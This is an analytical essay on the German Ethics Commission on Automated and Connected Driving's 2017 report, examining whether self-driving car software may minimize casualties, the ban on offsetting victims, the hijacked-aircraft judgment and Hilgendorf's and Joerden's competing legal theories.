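# The disagreement in Germany's ethics commission on automated driving over minimizing casualties

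## What the commission agreed on and what it left open

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016 to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. In June 2017 the panel of experts published a report with 20 rules, most of which cover matters such as licensing, liability, data and the handover of control between car and driver. Rule 9 covers the rare accident in which a car can no longer avoid hurting somebody but its software can still affect who is hurt. The members agreed that the software must not select victims by age or sex, and that nobody may treat one person's death as compensated for by the survival of others, which they called offsetting. They gave a hedged answer on whether a car may simply minimize the number of victims, and admitted in the explanatory text that they had not agreed on part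 of the question.

### Members and procedure

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) dates the commission's assignment to July 2016. The commission first met on 30 September of that year. Dobrindt and the chairman, Udo Di Fabio, presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to a notice from acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering (*BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines*, 2017).

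Di Fabio is a professor of public law in Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists him first among its 14 members. Lawyers were the largest group. Besides Di Fabio, they were Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer from Würzburg; Dirk Heckmann, who taught internet law in Passau and sat on the Bavarian Constitutional Court; and Kay Nehm, a former federal public prosecutor. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and Christoph Lütge came from philosophy and business ethics, Armin Grunwald from technology assessment, and Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann from software and engineering. Renata Jungo Brüngger was a manager at Daimler and Ulrich Eichhorn at Volkswagen. The other members were August Markl, president of the motoring club ADAC; Klaus Müller of the federation of consumer organizations; and Anton Losinger, a Catholic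 auxiliary bishop.

The commission divided its work among five groups. Hilgendorf chaired the one on "situations involving unavoidable harm", so his group was responsible for the question of minimizing casualties. The full commission met five times at the ministry, and its members also tried experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. At a separate session in January 2017, nine outside experts gave short talks and answered questions. One of them, the Munich philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, spoke about dilemma situations, in which a vehicle cannot avoid causing one of two evils. Two others, the theologian Peter Dabrock and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, discussed ethical questions that new technologies had raised in other fields.

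The members concentrated on cars that can do all the driving, at least on certain roads, and assumed that such a car could reliably predict who would suffer what harm from each manoeuvre. The Ethics Commission conceded that such predictions did not exist in 2017, at least not in the form that textbook cases assume.

### The switchman and the hijacked aircraft

German lawyers approach accidents of this kind through a case that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A switchman sees a goods train running towards a full passenger train and diverts the goods train into a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. English-speaking readers know a similar case, the trolley problem, from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Kirchmair argues that the lawyers' cases and the philosophers' cases differ in important ways, and that mixing them up has harmed the debate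 about self-driving cars. The commission mixed them up in one paragraph of its German report, where it switched from "switchman cases" to "trolley cases" as if the names were interchangeable.

German criminal law distinguishes between whether the switchman's act was unlawful and whether he is culpable, meaning that he can be blamed for it. On the prevailing view he acts unlawfully. The Criminal Code justifies an emergency act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms, and German lawyers hold that several lives do not outweigh one. He could lawfully have sent the train into a flock of sheep. The switchman may still escape punishment, because the law can excuse a person who acts under extreme pressure. The Code excuses people who save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. Most scholars accept an unwritten excuse for a switchman who saves strangers,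 but the courts have not expressly recognized it. The distinction also affects whether a track worker may defend himself. He may do so against an unlawful act, even one that is later excused, but he would have to put up with a lawful one.

Constitutional law limits what the state may permit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district in January 2003, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act. Its section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to destroy human lives and no other means would avert the danger. Eight judges of the Federal Constitutional Court, Di Fabio not among them, declared the provision void in the *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Part of their reasoning concerned the limits on deploying the armed forces inside Germany. In the part relevant to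 automated driving, they held that the state would be killing innocent passengers and crew "as a means to save others" and so treating them as mere objects, which violates their right to life and their human dignity.

Some lawyers had argued that the people on board were "doomed anyway". The Federal Constitutional Court replied that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and that officials on the ground could seldom be sure the passengers were doomed. It dismissed as a fiction the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding. The state must protect the people in the target area, but only by means that the constitution allows. The court saw no violation of dignity if only the attackers are on board, since they caused the danger and can end it at any time. It expressly left open how criminal law should judge an order to shoot down a plane with passengers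 if the order was given and carried out anyway. The judgment therefore stops lawmakers from declaring such a killing lawful in advance, but does not decide whether the person who shoots is culpable.

### Rules 8 and 9

The commission found it easier to rank property and animals below people than to choose among people. Under rule 7, the software must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents personal injury, which includes death. The members had doubts even about this rule, because a collision that damages only property might make a road tanker leak or bring down a city's power grid, and so harm people later. They adopted it anyway because they preferred a feasible rule that reduces accidents in most cases to a better one that engineers cannot yet build.

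In rule 8, the commission declined to set a standard for decisions between one life and another, because they depend on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, and so cannot be programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The commission then repeated the doctrine of the switchman case: a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. Courts reach such verdicts afterwards and take special circumstances into account, and the commission doubted that anyone could readily turn them into general instructions written beforehand. The doubt seems well founded, because the excuse rests on the pressure of having only a second to act, which a programmer does not face.

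The explanatory text gives another reason for reluctance. A driver on a hillside road who comes upon several children playing can choose to drive off the cliff to avoid them. If software makes that choice, someone else has decided in advance that he should die. The commission regarded this as a loss of self-determination, even if the programmer's decision is ethically right.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Neither ban has an exception. The rule then says that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." General programming is a rule that engineers fix in the software before any accident, when nobody knows whom it will affect. People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those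 who do not. The commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably does, but one who steps into the road is a harder case. The commission added in the explanatory text that car users have no duty to give up their own lives for others either.

The German original, the Ethik-Kommission's *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), has *kann vertretbar sein* where the English translation has "may be justifiable". *Vertretbar* means defensible. German lawyers use it for a position that a competent person can hold even though others reject it. It is weaker than *gerechtfertigt*, their word for an act that is justified and therefore lawful, and the English "justifiable" blurs the difference. The verb *kann* softens the sentence further. Two other rules use the same construction with a condition: more highly automated systems can be ethically required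 if they use existing potential to reduce harm, and self-learning systems can be permissible if, and as far as, they make driving safer. Rule 9 has no condition, so readers have to look in the explanatory text to find out when it is defensible to aim for fewer victims.

Rules 8 and 9 are hard to reconcile. Software that aims to reduce the number of victims may have to choose between harming one person and harming three, and according to rule 8, such a decision cannot be programmed beyond ethical doubt. In rule 5, the commission also defined a dilemma as a choice between evils that cannot be weighed against each other. The rules can still be consistent, because a policy may be defensible without being beyond question, and one can judge a general policy without judging every case it will apply to. But this reconciliation is rather weak, since the commission's scepticism in rule 8 was about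 general instructions written in advance, and general programming consists of such instructions.

### The three claims of section 1.6

The commission explained rule 9 in section 1.6 of its report, which is a little over a page long. The section's heading rules out selecting humans and offsetting victims but includes a principle of damage minimization. The members began with the Aviation Security Act judgment, noted that both constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it, and still advised lawmakers to observe it. They then made three claims with very different degrees of confidence.

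The Ethics Commission concluded that programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. On that condition, the software could prefer property damage to injury and injury to death, and could minimize the number of people injured or killed. The commission argued that this case differs from those of the hijacked aircraft and the switchman because the identity of the victims is still unknown. Using compulsory vaccination as an illustration, the members reasoned that such programming was in the interest even of those it later harmed. They worded the conclusion carefully, saying that the programming "could" be justified, "at any rate" without breaching the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the constitution. They did not settle whether the right to life or the Criminal Code might prohibit it.

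However, the members held that equal risk beforehand does not make it permissible to sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. They classified every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong and called the individual "sacrosanct". In their view, nobody is obliged to die for others, even if those others have no other hope of rescue. The commission used a comparison with airbags to explain why this does not make manufacturers liable for every death. A death caused by an airbag inflating improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it has done everything that could reasonably be expected to keep such risks low. In the same way, the commission could permit the programming and still call each resulting death a wrong.

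The remaining claim concerns people who are all in danger before the car does anything. Where several lives are "already imminently threatened" and the only thing that matters is to save as many innocent people as possible, the commission thought a different decision might be called for. It seemed reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people. (The German text again uses *vertretbar*, the word from rule 9.) Unlike a sacrifice, such a manoeuvre endangers nobody who was safe before. A participant in the discussions gave an example in the trade paper Automobilwoche. Three children jump into the road in front of a car that has little room to move, one in front of its left side and two in front of its right. The car hits all three if it does not steer, but only one if it steers left.

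Taken literally, however, the commission's description fits both this example and the hijacked aircraft, because the passengers and the people in the target area are all in imminent danger and shooting the plane down would result in the fewest deaths. The Constitutional Court had ruled out shooting down such an aircraft and rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. The commission did not explain in section 1.6 how to distinguish the two cases.

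### How far the admission reaches

Directly after the claim about people already in danger, the members admitted that they had not yet been able to bring their discussion on this point to a satisfactory end or to reach a consensus "in every respect". That phrase implies that they agreed on part of the matter. They suggested in-depth studies.

It is less clear whether the admission also covers the claim that programming lowers everyone's risk, on which the allowance in rule 9 rests. The German text supports a narrow reading, because both the opening *hier* and the word *insoweit* ("to that extent", which the translators rendered as "thus") in the call for studies refer back to the people already in danger. What participants said afterwards fits this reading. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge said that there had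 been much debate about whether a car should count victims, but that the members had concluded "that one can justify a reduction in the number of casualties". He distinguished the aircraft case on the same ground as the report, because an aircraft carries real people whom we can identify, while the programmer does not know who the victims will be. The participant in Automobilwoche, however, said that the group had discussed the case of the three children without reaching a final solution.

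Some evidence suggests the opposite. The footnote to the call for studies refers to literature on the whole complex of questions (*zum Gesamtkomplex*), and in a 2017 response printed by the Bundestag, the government put the call for further study straight after the allowance for general programming. There is also a stronger, substantive reason. The ban on sacrifice excludes from the programming every case in which the car would have to steer into someone who was safe. Among the remaining cases, those in which the car must choose how many people to kill look much like the case of the three children. Members who could not agree about the children could hardly have agreed on what the software should do when it has to compare numbers of deaths.

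The allowance still applies to some cases. Lütge told TUM that a car that can either graze several people or fatally injure one should avoid the fatal injury, and that preference does not require comparing numbers of deaths. Most plausibly, the members accepted the principle behind rule 9 and left its hardest application open. If so, the hedge in *kann vertretbar sein* reflects the missing condition of equal risk at least as much as dissent.

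Who disagreed with whom remains unknown, because in section 1.6 the Ethics Commission named no camps, attributed no view to any member and recorded neither a vote nor a dissenting opinion. The footnote on further reading is of limited help, since Hilgendorf is the only author it lists who sat on the commission. Nida-Rümelin and Dieter Birnbacher had spoken at the January hearing, and the others are listed as neither members nor speakers.

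## Can a rule fixed in advance be in everyone's interest?

The commission's argument for general programming takes up only a few sentences of section 1.6. It has four steps:

1. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom it will later injure or kill.
2. The software reduces the risk to every road user equally.
3. It was therefore also in the interest of the people who later die, as long as nobody could tell who they would be.
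4. Programming of this kind does not violate the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

The members did not explain how the conclusion about dignity follows from the claim about interests. They probably had in mind the principle from the Aviation Security Act judgment that the state must not treat innocent people as mere instruments. It is hard to say that the state is treating someone this way if a rule protects them as much as it protects everyone else.

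That the victims are unknown does little by itself to show that a rule is in everyone's interest. If engineers programmed cars always to hit the smaller of two vehicles, they would not know the victims' names either, but every motorcyclist could tell that the rule was bad for him. The argument depends mainly on the claim that everyone's risk falls equally. One can accept the reasoning and still doubt that any real software would meet that condition.

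### The comparison with vaccination

The Ethics Commission illustrated the argument with compulsory vaccination. Vaccination lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The members inferred that vaccination is in the interest of everyone, including those few. The comparison holds at the time a state or manufacturer adopts a policy of minimizing casualties, because the later victims then have the same reason to support it as everyone else.

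The comparison with vaccination works less well for the moment when the harm happens. A doctor vaccinates a patient partly for that patient's own protection, without knowing that he will have a rare reaction. If the doctor did know, for example because the patient had an allergy, he would have to leave him out, however useful the programme was for others. A car's sensors detect the pedestrian before the car steers towards him, and the manoeuvre protects only other people. The pedestrian may have benefited from the rule on earlier journeys, but he gets nothing from this application of it. Few supporters of vaccination would accept a doctor giving a patient a dose he knew would kill him in order to stop an outbreak.

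Real software could only estimate what will happen, so its decisions would be closer to vaccination than the textbook cases are. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, the law professor von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) gave the example of a pedestrian on the pavement who has an 85% chance of injury and a 55% chance of death if the car swerves. That is still much more like the textbook cases than like vaccination, though at much lower percentages the manoeuvre would resemble the small risks that every driver imposes on other people.

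### An invented example: lone travellers and groups

Suppose ten unavoidable collisions occur among 1,000 people. In each collision, the car must hit either a group of three or a lone person, and everyone it hits dies. Nobody is in more than one collision. A car that chooses at random kills two people per collision on average, or 20 in total. A car that always spares the group kills 10.

The collisions involve 40 of the 1,000 people. If everyone is equally likely to be among them, random choice gives each person a 2% risk of death, however he travels. The effect of sparing groups depends on who travels alone:

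| How people travel | Risk if the car chooses at random | Risk if the car spares the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alone equally often | 2% | 1% |
| Half the people are alone in 10% of their collisions, the other half in 40% | 2% | 0.4% for the first half, 1.6% for the other |
| 250 people always travel alone, 750 always in threes | 2% | 4% for those alone, 0% for those in threes |

If everyone is alone equally often, the commission's argument holds. Each person's risk falls by half, and even the ten who die had good reason to want the rule. If the same 250 people always travel alone, the car still kills only ten, but all ten come from those 250, whose risk doubles, so the equal-reduction condition fails even though fewer people die. Those 250 know that they travel alone, so they can object before anyone writes the software, even if the programmer does not know their names.

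In the middle row, everyone's risk falls, so everyone has a reason to support the rule, but it falls much further for some people than for others. (In this example, sparing groups benefits anyone who is alone in fewer than half of their collisions.) The commission treated a gain for everyone and an equal gain for everyone as the same condition. To show that the programming was in the victims' own interest, it needed only to require that everyone gain, but it required that they gain equally, which hardly any real software could achieve.

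One could argue to the 250 that they would choose to spare groups if they did not know how they travel, because the average risk falls from 2% to 1%. But this interest is hypothetical, and the commission wrote about the interest of the people actually harmed.

The result also depends on what one compares the software with, which the commission did not specify in section 1.6. If human drivers would expose everyone in the example to a 5% risk of death, even people who always travel alone gain from a car that spares groups, since their risk falls to 4%. But comparing the car with human drivers is too lenient a test. If automated cars were safe enough, a car that always hit the older of two people could also leave everyone better off than human drivers do, and rule 9 prohibits such a car without exception. To justify a crash rule, one has to compare it with other rules for the same car.

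Real road users also differ in how likely they are to die in a crash. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites figures showing that a woman is 28% more likely to die in a two-car collision than a male driver of similar age, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. Software that minimizes deaths would therefore often decide against men and younger people. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers this justified, because preventing deaths has the highest priority and software that ignored age and sex in its forecasts would put women and older people at a disadvantage. But the risk to young men would then fall by less than the risk to others, or even rise. Such software is also hard to reconcile with the ban on distinguishing by age and gender, unless that ban covers only the choice of victim and not the forecast of injuries.

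The commission did not discuss in section 1.6 what should happen if a rule lowers some people's risk and raises that of others, although it cited an article on this problem. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, which the commission cited under the names of both Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, discussed programming that weighs potential victims against one another to minimize the number and severity of injuries. He treated a higher risk for certain groups as one of the central problems of such programming, along with fairness, wrong incentives and the danger of using victims as instruments. If cars steered towards the better protected of two cyclists, for instance, wearing a helmet would become a disadvantage.

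### The person in front of the car

Immediately after the equal-risk argument, the commission ruled out sacrificing one person to save several. Yet it had just used the phrase "those sacrificed" for the people harmed by the programming that argument justified. Software has no effect until a car carries it out, and by then a particular person is in front of the sensors. If it is wrong for the car to steer into him, it seems odd that engineers may program it to do so.

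Both the commission and Christoph Lütge distinguished general programming from shooting down a hijacked plane by arguing that the programmer does not know the victims. But parliament did not know them either when it passed the Aviation Security Act, and the provision that the Constitutional Court declared void was a general rule for future cases. Its supporters could even have argued that it lowered most people's total risk, since most people spend far more time on the ground than in the air. And when the car has to act, there are identifiable people on the road, just as there are in the plane. So the timing of the decision cannot be the only difference between the two cases.

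The court held that the state would be killing the passengers in the plane as a means to save others, even though they contribute nothing to the rescue of people on the ground. The pedestrian's presence also does nothing to save the group, since the car would have avoided the group just as well if the pavement had been empty. By the court's reasoning, the car could still be using him as a means.

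The best reply is that every design will kill particular people, including one that simply brakes and stays in its lane and one that chooses at random. The participant whom Automobilwoche interviewed pointed out that installing a random generator is also a human decision, for which people remain responsible. Since engineers must choose some design, they can justify their choice to each road user by showing that it gives him a lower risk than the alternatives. Anyone who demanded a different design would be asking for a higher risk for himself and others. The engineers have not treated the person whom the car hits as worth less than the others, because the same rule would have protected him if he had been among them.

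Existing law gives this reply some support. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that German law already allocates some risks of death in advance. Waiting lists for donor organs take account of need, prospects of success and waiting time, and police law allows officers to shoot an attacker if that is the only way to save the victim. In her view, fixing such criteria beforehand does not in itself violate human dignity and can even protect it, because lawmakers can ensure that the criteria respect everyone's equal right to life. Degrading people to mere means would violate dignity, as would valuing some people's right to life less than that of others.

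But these precedents do not settle the matter. A patient who receives no organ dies of his disease, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement would have been unharmed if the car had not swerved. The attacker, unlike the pedestrian, caused the danger himself. Von Ungern-Sternberg also mentions lotteries, such as the American draft for the Vietnam War, as a way of spreading risk equally. A random generator in a car would do the same. She writes that the state has some discretion when it distributes scarce organs but carries an especially heavy burden of justification for deliberate killing. A car that swerves into someone who was safe is much closer to deliberate killing than to the distribution of organs.

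The commission's two claims are consistent if the ban on sacrifice limits what the programming may contain. Engineers may then write software that brakes as hard as possible and gives avoiding deaths priority over avoiding injuries, but they may not program it to steer towards people who were safe, even if that would lower everyone's risk. On this reading, general programming must benefit everyone in advance, but that benefit alone does not justify it. The equal-risk argument therefore justifies much less than it first seems to. In the invented example, it would not justify swerving into a lone person on the pavement to spare the group.

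### Public statements by members and invited experts

Besides defending the reduction of casualties, Lütge discussed another case in his interview with TUM, in which a child suddenly appears ahead of a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop. He said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver and that the only option is to brake as effectively as possible. This fits the reading that the ban limits the programming, but the example weighs one life against one other, so it does not test what he thought about the number of people at risk. Lütge, Kriebitz and Max (2019), in *Ethische und rechtliche Herausforderungen des autonomen Fahrens*, later listed among their central questions whether it is ethically justified to weigh human lives in critical situations.

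Auxiliary Bishop Anton Losinger rejected deciding by numbers much more firmly at the start of the commission's work. In *Kein Raum ohne Ethik* (2016), an interview by Thorsten and Victoria Fels, he commented on a television play in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked plane with 164 passengers to save 70,000 people in a football stadium. About 86% of viewers had voted to acquit the pilot. Asked whether he agreed, Losinger answered "under no circumstances" and added that the number of lives is not a criterion for deciding who may live. He thought that tragic dilemmas on the road could never really be solved. Taken literally, his remark about numbers would rule out any software that counts victims. But he was answering a question about the plane, more than seven months before the commission published its report, so the interview does not show what he thought of the equal-risk argument.

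Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, considered the subject less important than the public did. In Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), published when the commission first met, he argued that the main ethical problem was normal traffic, which kills about 3,500 people a year in Germany, and that new forms of mobility had to be better overall. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, he said again that trolley problems have no special importance, since driving schools do not prepare learners for them either. He was commenting on a large online game in which players chose whom a car should hit, and he denied that games or polls can justify ethical norms. Neither statement concerns the number of victims. His demand for overall improvement is a standard for admitting automated cars to the roads, and it does not help in choosing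 between two crash rules for the same car.

The philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann chaired the working group on ethical questions beyond road traffic, but that role does not show what he thought about minimizing casualties. The members cited an article on automated driving by Dieter Birnbacher and Wolfgang Birnbacher but did not describe its argument, so the citation does not show Dieter Birnbacher's view either.

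Nida-Rümelin replaced Udo Di Fabio as a main speaker at the German Ethics Council's annual conference on 21 June 2017, the day after Di Fabio had presented the report. According to the transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017), Nida-Rümelin was pleased with the report on the whole but objected to any software that simply looks for the best total outcome. He argued that individual rights hold even when infringing them would increase the total benefit. He also believed that there are genuine dilemmas in which every available choice is wrong, and said that the commission had discussed them with him at its hearing.

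Nida-Rümelin saw a categorical difference between a driver who chooses to drive off a cliff to save three children and software that would steer the car the same way. The driver takes personal responsibility for his decision, but whether we want software to follow such a rule in general is a public question. For the time being, he wanted to keep the driver responsible in confusing situations. He did not discuss whether a rule that lowers everyone's risk would answer his objection about rights.

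The moderator, Carl Friedrich Gethmann, then asked Nida-Rümelin to suppose that automated cars prevented all 3,500 road deaths a year but that technical faults killed 350 other people who would otherwise have lived. Nida-Rümelin avoided the choice by recommending that cars keep a driver in reserve, as airliners keep a pilot. Gethmann's case resembles vaccination more closely than the commission's own case does, because nobody selects the 350, even at the moment of the accident. The analogy therefore supports allowing automated cars on the road much more strongly than it supports programming them to minimize the number of victims.

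## May numbers decide among people already in danger?

The ban on sacrifice leaves open what a car should do when everyone it might hit is already in danger, and the commission could not fully agree on this question. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the working group responsible for it, argued in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017) that the law should require the car to kill as few people as possible, but that each of those deaths would still be unlawful. He edited the volume and dated its preface 20 November 2016, less than two months after the commission first met, so the chapter shows his own view and not the commission's debate. He repeated the argument in an English version whose preface dates from December 2017, half a year after the commission's report. The commission did not record whether its other lawyers, such as Dirk Heckmann and Kay Nehm, agreed with him.

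### More deaths are a greater wrong

Hilgendorf holds that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, even if it saves 100,000 others. (By "innocent" he means anyone who has no special duty to face danger, unlike an attacker, a soldier or a rescue worker.) He rejects the conclusion that several lives outweigh one, though he does not object to weighing lives as such. He bases this on the decision of the framers of the German constitution, after 1945, to put the individual at the centre of the legal order. An early draft opened with the sentence that the state exists for the sake of people, and not people for the sake of the state. Larger numbers put more psychological pressure on a person who has to choose, and Hilgendorf accepts that the law may excuse that person for this reason, but the act remains unlawful.

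Hilgendorf also argues that the number of deaths still matters. If the law treated three deaths as no worse than one, it would treat the two additional people as negligible, which would hardly respect them as individuals. He concludes that the law must require as few deaths of innocent people as possible. He calls this a gradation of wrong (*Abstufung im Unrecht*, or "degrees of wrong" in the English version), meaning that every such killing is a wrong, but killing more people is a greater wrong than killing fewer.

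To show that numbers matter, Hilgendorf imagined a misanthropic programmer whose cars always kill as many people as possible when they have to choose. He then imagined software that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main, in Bavaria, and as many as possible north of it. Anyone who believes that three deaths are no worse than one should have no objection to either program.

The example is effective against the claim that numbers make no difference, but it does not show that a car must always minimize casualties. Hilgendorf conceded in a footnote that people dislike the "Bavaria-friendly" software largely because it treats people unequally according to where they are. Each northerner can also complain, without adding up lives, that he runs a higher risk of death than he would under the southern rule. And a sceptic can reject both programs and prefer a third, such as one that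 chooses at random.

Hilgendorf also pointed out that German law already counts lives in some contexts. A court may punish someone who has killed many people more severely than someone who has killed one. If the police have two equally effective ways to carry out an operation, one endangering a single bystander and the other endangering five, they must choose the first. Even against a group of terrorists, they must use the method that kills the fewest. The bystander example is the closest to a car's choice, but it concerns people whom the police put at risk. Hilgendorf asked whether the same rule should apply if the bystanders were almost certain to die, but he did not argue for an answer. He was also less sure about a lifeguard who can rescue either one child or a group of three, because German criminal lawyers have not settled whether the lifeguard must save the group.

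### When the car should steer and when it should not

Hilgendorf lets numbers decide only some cases. He first asks whether the people concerned were in the same danger before the car's system made its decision.

| Situation | Same danger beforehand? | Hilgendorf's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three children jump in front of a car. It hits all three if it does not steer, two if it steers right and one if it steers left. | Yes | Steer left |
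| Three injured people lie ahead of a car that cannot stop. One person stands at the roadside, where the car would kill him if it swerved. | No | Do not swerve |
| The pilot of a crashing passenger plane can bring it down on a thinly or a densely populated area. | Yes, if the plane is still far from both | Choose the thinly populated area |
| A car is heading for a group of people lying on the road. It could spare them by driving into a concrete pillar, which would kill its occupants. | No | No duty to hit the pillar |
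| A car is heading for a broken-down lorry full of explosives. The blast would kill the three people in the lorry and the driver of the car. | Yes | Try to swerve, even at great risk to the driver |

A participant in the commission's discussions later described the case of the children in Automobilwoche. The case combines two decisions: whether to leave the straight course and which way to steer. The first requires no counting, because steering left saves two children and leaves the third no worse off than driving straight on would. Steering right would also be better than driving straight on, since it saves the child on the left and leaves the other two no worse off. The only reason to choose left over right is that it saves more children. People who reject all counting could therefore agree that the car should steer but disagree about the direction. The commission's partial agreement may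 have been of this kind, but the commission gave no details.

The lorry case is easier than it looks because the driver would die in the explosion anyway. Swerving can only improve his chances, so nobody has to compare one life with three.

In the roadside case, Hilgendorf rejects swerving, even though his own principle of the lesser evil seems to support it, since one death is a lesser wrong than three. The car threatens only the three people on the road, and swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the expense of someone who was safe. He considers this incompatible with the supreme value of the individual. He is less certain here than about the children, writing only that there is much to be said for this view and admitting that public morality is not quite clear on the point.

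### Who belongs to a danger community

Hilgendorf calls people who face the same danger before the decision a danger community. He includes people who are all "in principle" equally endangered, even if they are not yet in acute and concrete danger, and calls this a symmetrical danger community. The commission worded its exception more narrowly, to cover lives that are "already imminently threatened".

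While the pilot's plane is still far away, people in the village and people in the city are equally at risk, so they form a danger community on Hilgendorf's definition, and the pilot has a legal duty to steer toward the village. But neither group is imminently threatened yet, so the commission's exception would not cover this choice if its wording applied to aircraft, and one could argue that the pilot was sacrificing the villagers.

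The difference would matter if a car's brakes failed just before a fork, with one person on the left branch and three on the right. All four are in principle equally endangered, so Hilgendorf's rule sends the car left. Whether all four are imminently threatened is debatable, because those on the branch the car does not take will be unharmed. Read strictly, the commission's exception applies only to people whom the car would hit if it did nothing, so it never makes anyone worse off than he would have been without the manoeuvre. The wide definition turns an exception for rescuing people into a general rule for choosing victims, since the person on the left, whom the car was not already bound to hit, would die only because fewer people were on his side.

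It also makes the result depend on when one asks who is in danger. When engineers write the software, almost all road users are in principle endangered, including the man who will one day stand at the roadside. If they all formed a danger community at that point, the car would have to swerve into him to save the three injured people, reversing the result in Hilgendorf's second case. Hilgendorf avoids this by looking at the situation just before the system decides. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, observed that criminal lawyers concentrate on whether one interest substantially outweighs another and hardly discuss the law's other conditions, such as whether there is a present danger.

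Neither definition distinguishes the three children from the people in the hijacked aircraft and its target area. On Hilgendorf's theory, killing the passengers would be unlawful but the lesser wrong, so the law would have to require shooting down the aircraft. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the state may not even permit this. To respect that judgment, Hilgendorf would have to explain why the people in the aircraft and the target area do not form a danger community, and his definition gives no reason.

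### Probabilities and random choice

Hilgendorf would take the probability of injury into account, because the Criminal Code's provision on emergencies refers to the degree of the danger and because most people would find this right. He would have the car expose one or two people to a slight risk of death rather than almost certainly kill another person. He offered no formula, and he thought that for the foreseeable future engineers would not be able to calculate exact probabilities and would have to rely on judgments such as "almost certain" or "very unlikely".

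This advice on probability can conflict with Hilgendorf's rule against redistributing danger. Suppose a car will almost certainly kill a person lying on the road unless it swerves, which would expose a pedestrian to a slight risk of death. The advice favours swerving, but Hilgendorf said in his closing theses that a car should not expose people who were safe to a deadly risk or a risk of serious injury. The pedestrian in von Ungern-Sternberg's example, who would have a 55% chance of dying, clearly falls under that rule. It is much less clear whether the rule should protect someone with a 1% chance. Almost every emergency manoeuvre puts someone at a small risk, so this conflict matters more in practice than most textbook cases.

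Hilgendorf rejected a random generator for the case of the three children. It might select the straight course and kill all three, and he asked who could explain that to the parents. Like the participant in Automobilwoche, he held people responsible for leaving the matter to chance. The argument about the parents is weaker than it seems, because engineers could limit the generator to left and right. Each child would then have a 50% chance of survival, whereas under Hilgendorf's rule the child on the left has none. However, an average of 1.5 children would die instead of one. The real disagreement is whether an equal chance justifies that increase, and the example of all three dying does not help to settle it.

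Hilgendorf called random choice unconvincing but possibly *vertretbar* (defensible), so he used the word for a position he rejected. The commission used the same word for the demand to kill as few people as possible, which Hilgendorf had called ethically and legally required. It therefore endorsed his rule much less strongly than he did.

### Is counting a form of offsetting?

A critic may object that if a car steers towards one child because there are two on the other side, it offsets one life against two, whatever lawyers call it. Hilgendorf would reply that saving two children does not make up for the death of one. That death remains unlawful, and the child and his parents may resist rather than accept it.

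This right to resist is narrow. Hilgendorf notes that ordinary self-defence would usually not apply, because a car is not a human attacker. The victim would have to rely on the emergency provision, which would justify wrecking the car but, on Hilgendorf's own reading, would not justify diverting it into the other two children. In the pilot's case he goes further and says that the people on the ground may shoot down the approaching plane. That is hard to reconcile with the first half of his theory, because they would be killing innocent passengers, which he says is never lawful. His answer to the objection is therefore sound as a matter of definition, but it gives the child on the left little protection.

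The line between the children and the roadside case is also very thin. If the child on the left stood half a metre further out, the car would miss him on its straight course. Steering towards him would then endanger someone who was safe, so the car would have to carry on and kill the other two instead of steering and killing one. The law often has to draw such lines, and this one at least marks a real difference, because steering towards a child already in the car's path leaves him no worse off than doing nothing. But if a sensor misjudges his position slightly, the car will apply the wrong rule.

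Jan Joerden, a criminal lawyer and legal philosopher, instead draws the line between acting and not acting. In his chapter for the same volume, he described a car with five people in it that rolls out of a driveway in front of an automated car, which can avoid it only by swerving and killing a child on the pavement. He concluded that the automated car must drive on and kill the five. Hilgendorf would reach the same result for a different reason. Joerden argued that the German solution to the switchman case has a second premise, often left unstated by lawyers, that killing by an act is worse than letting people die. The switchman must therefore leave the points alone even if there are five people on each track. By the same reasoning, Joerden considered it unlawful for the automated car to swerve, and he also rejected choosing at random. He accepted a lottery between two equally suitable patients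 for one donor heart because either choice would be lawful, but he compared a lottery between a lawful and an unlawful manoeuvre to letting chance decide whether a car drives through town at 50 or 100 km/h.

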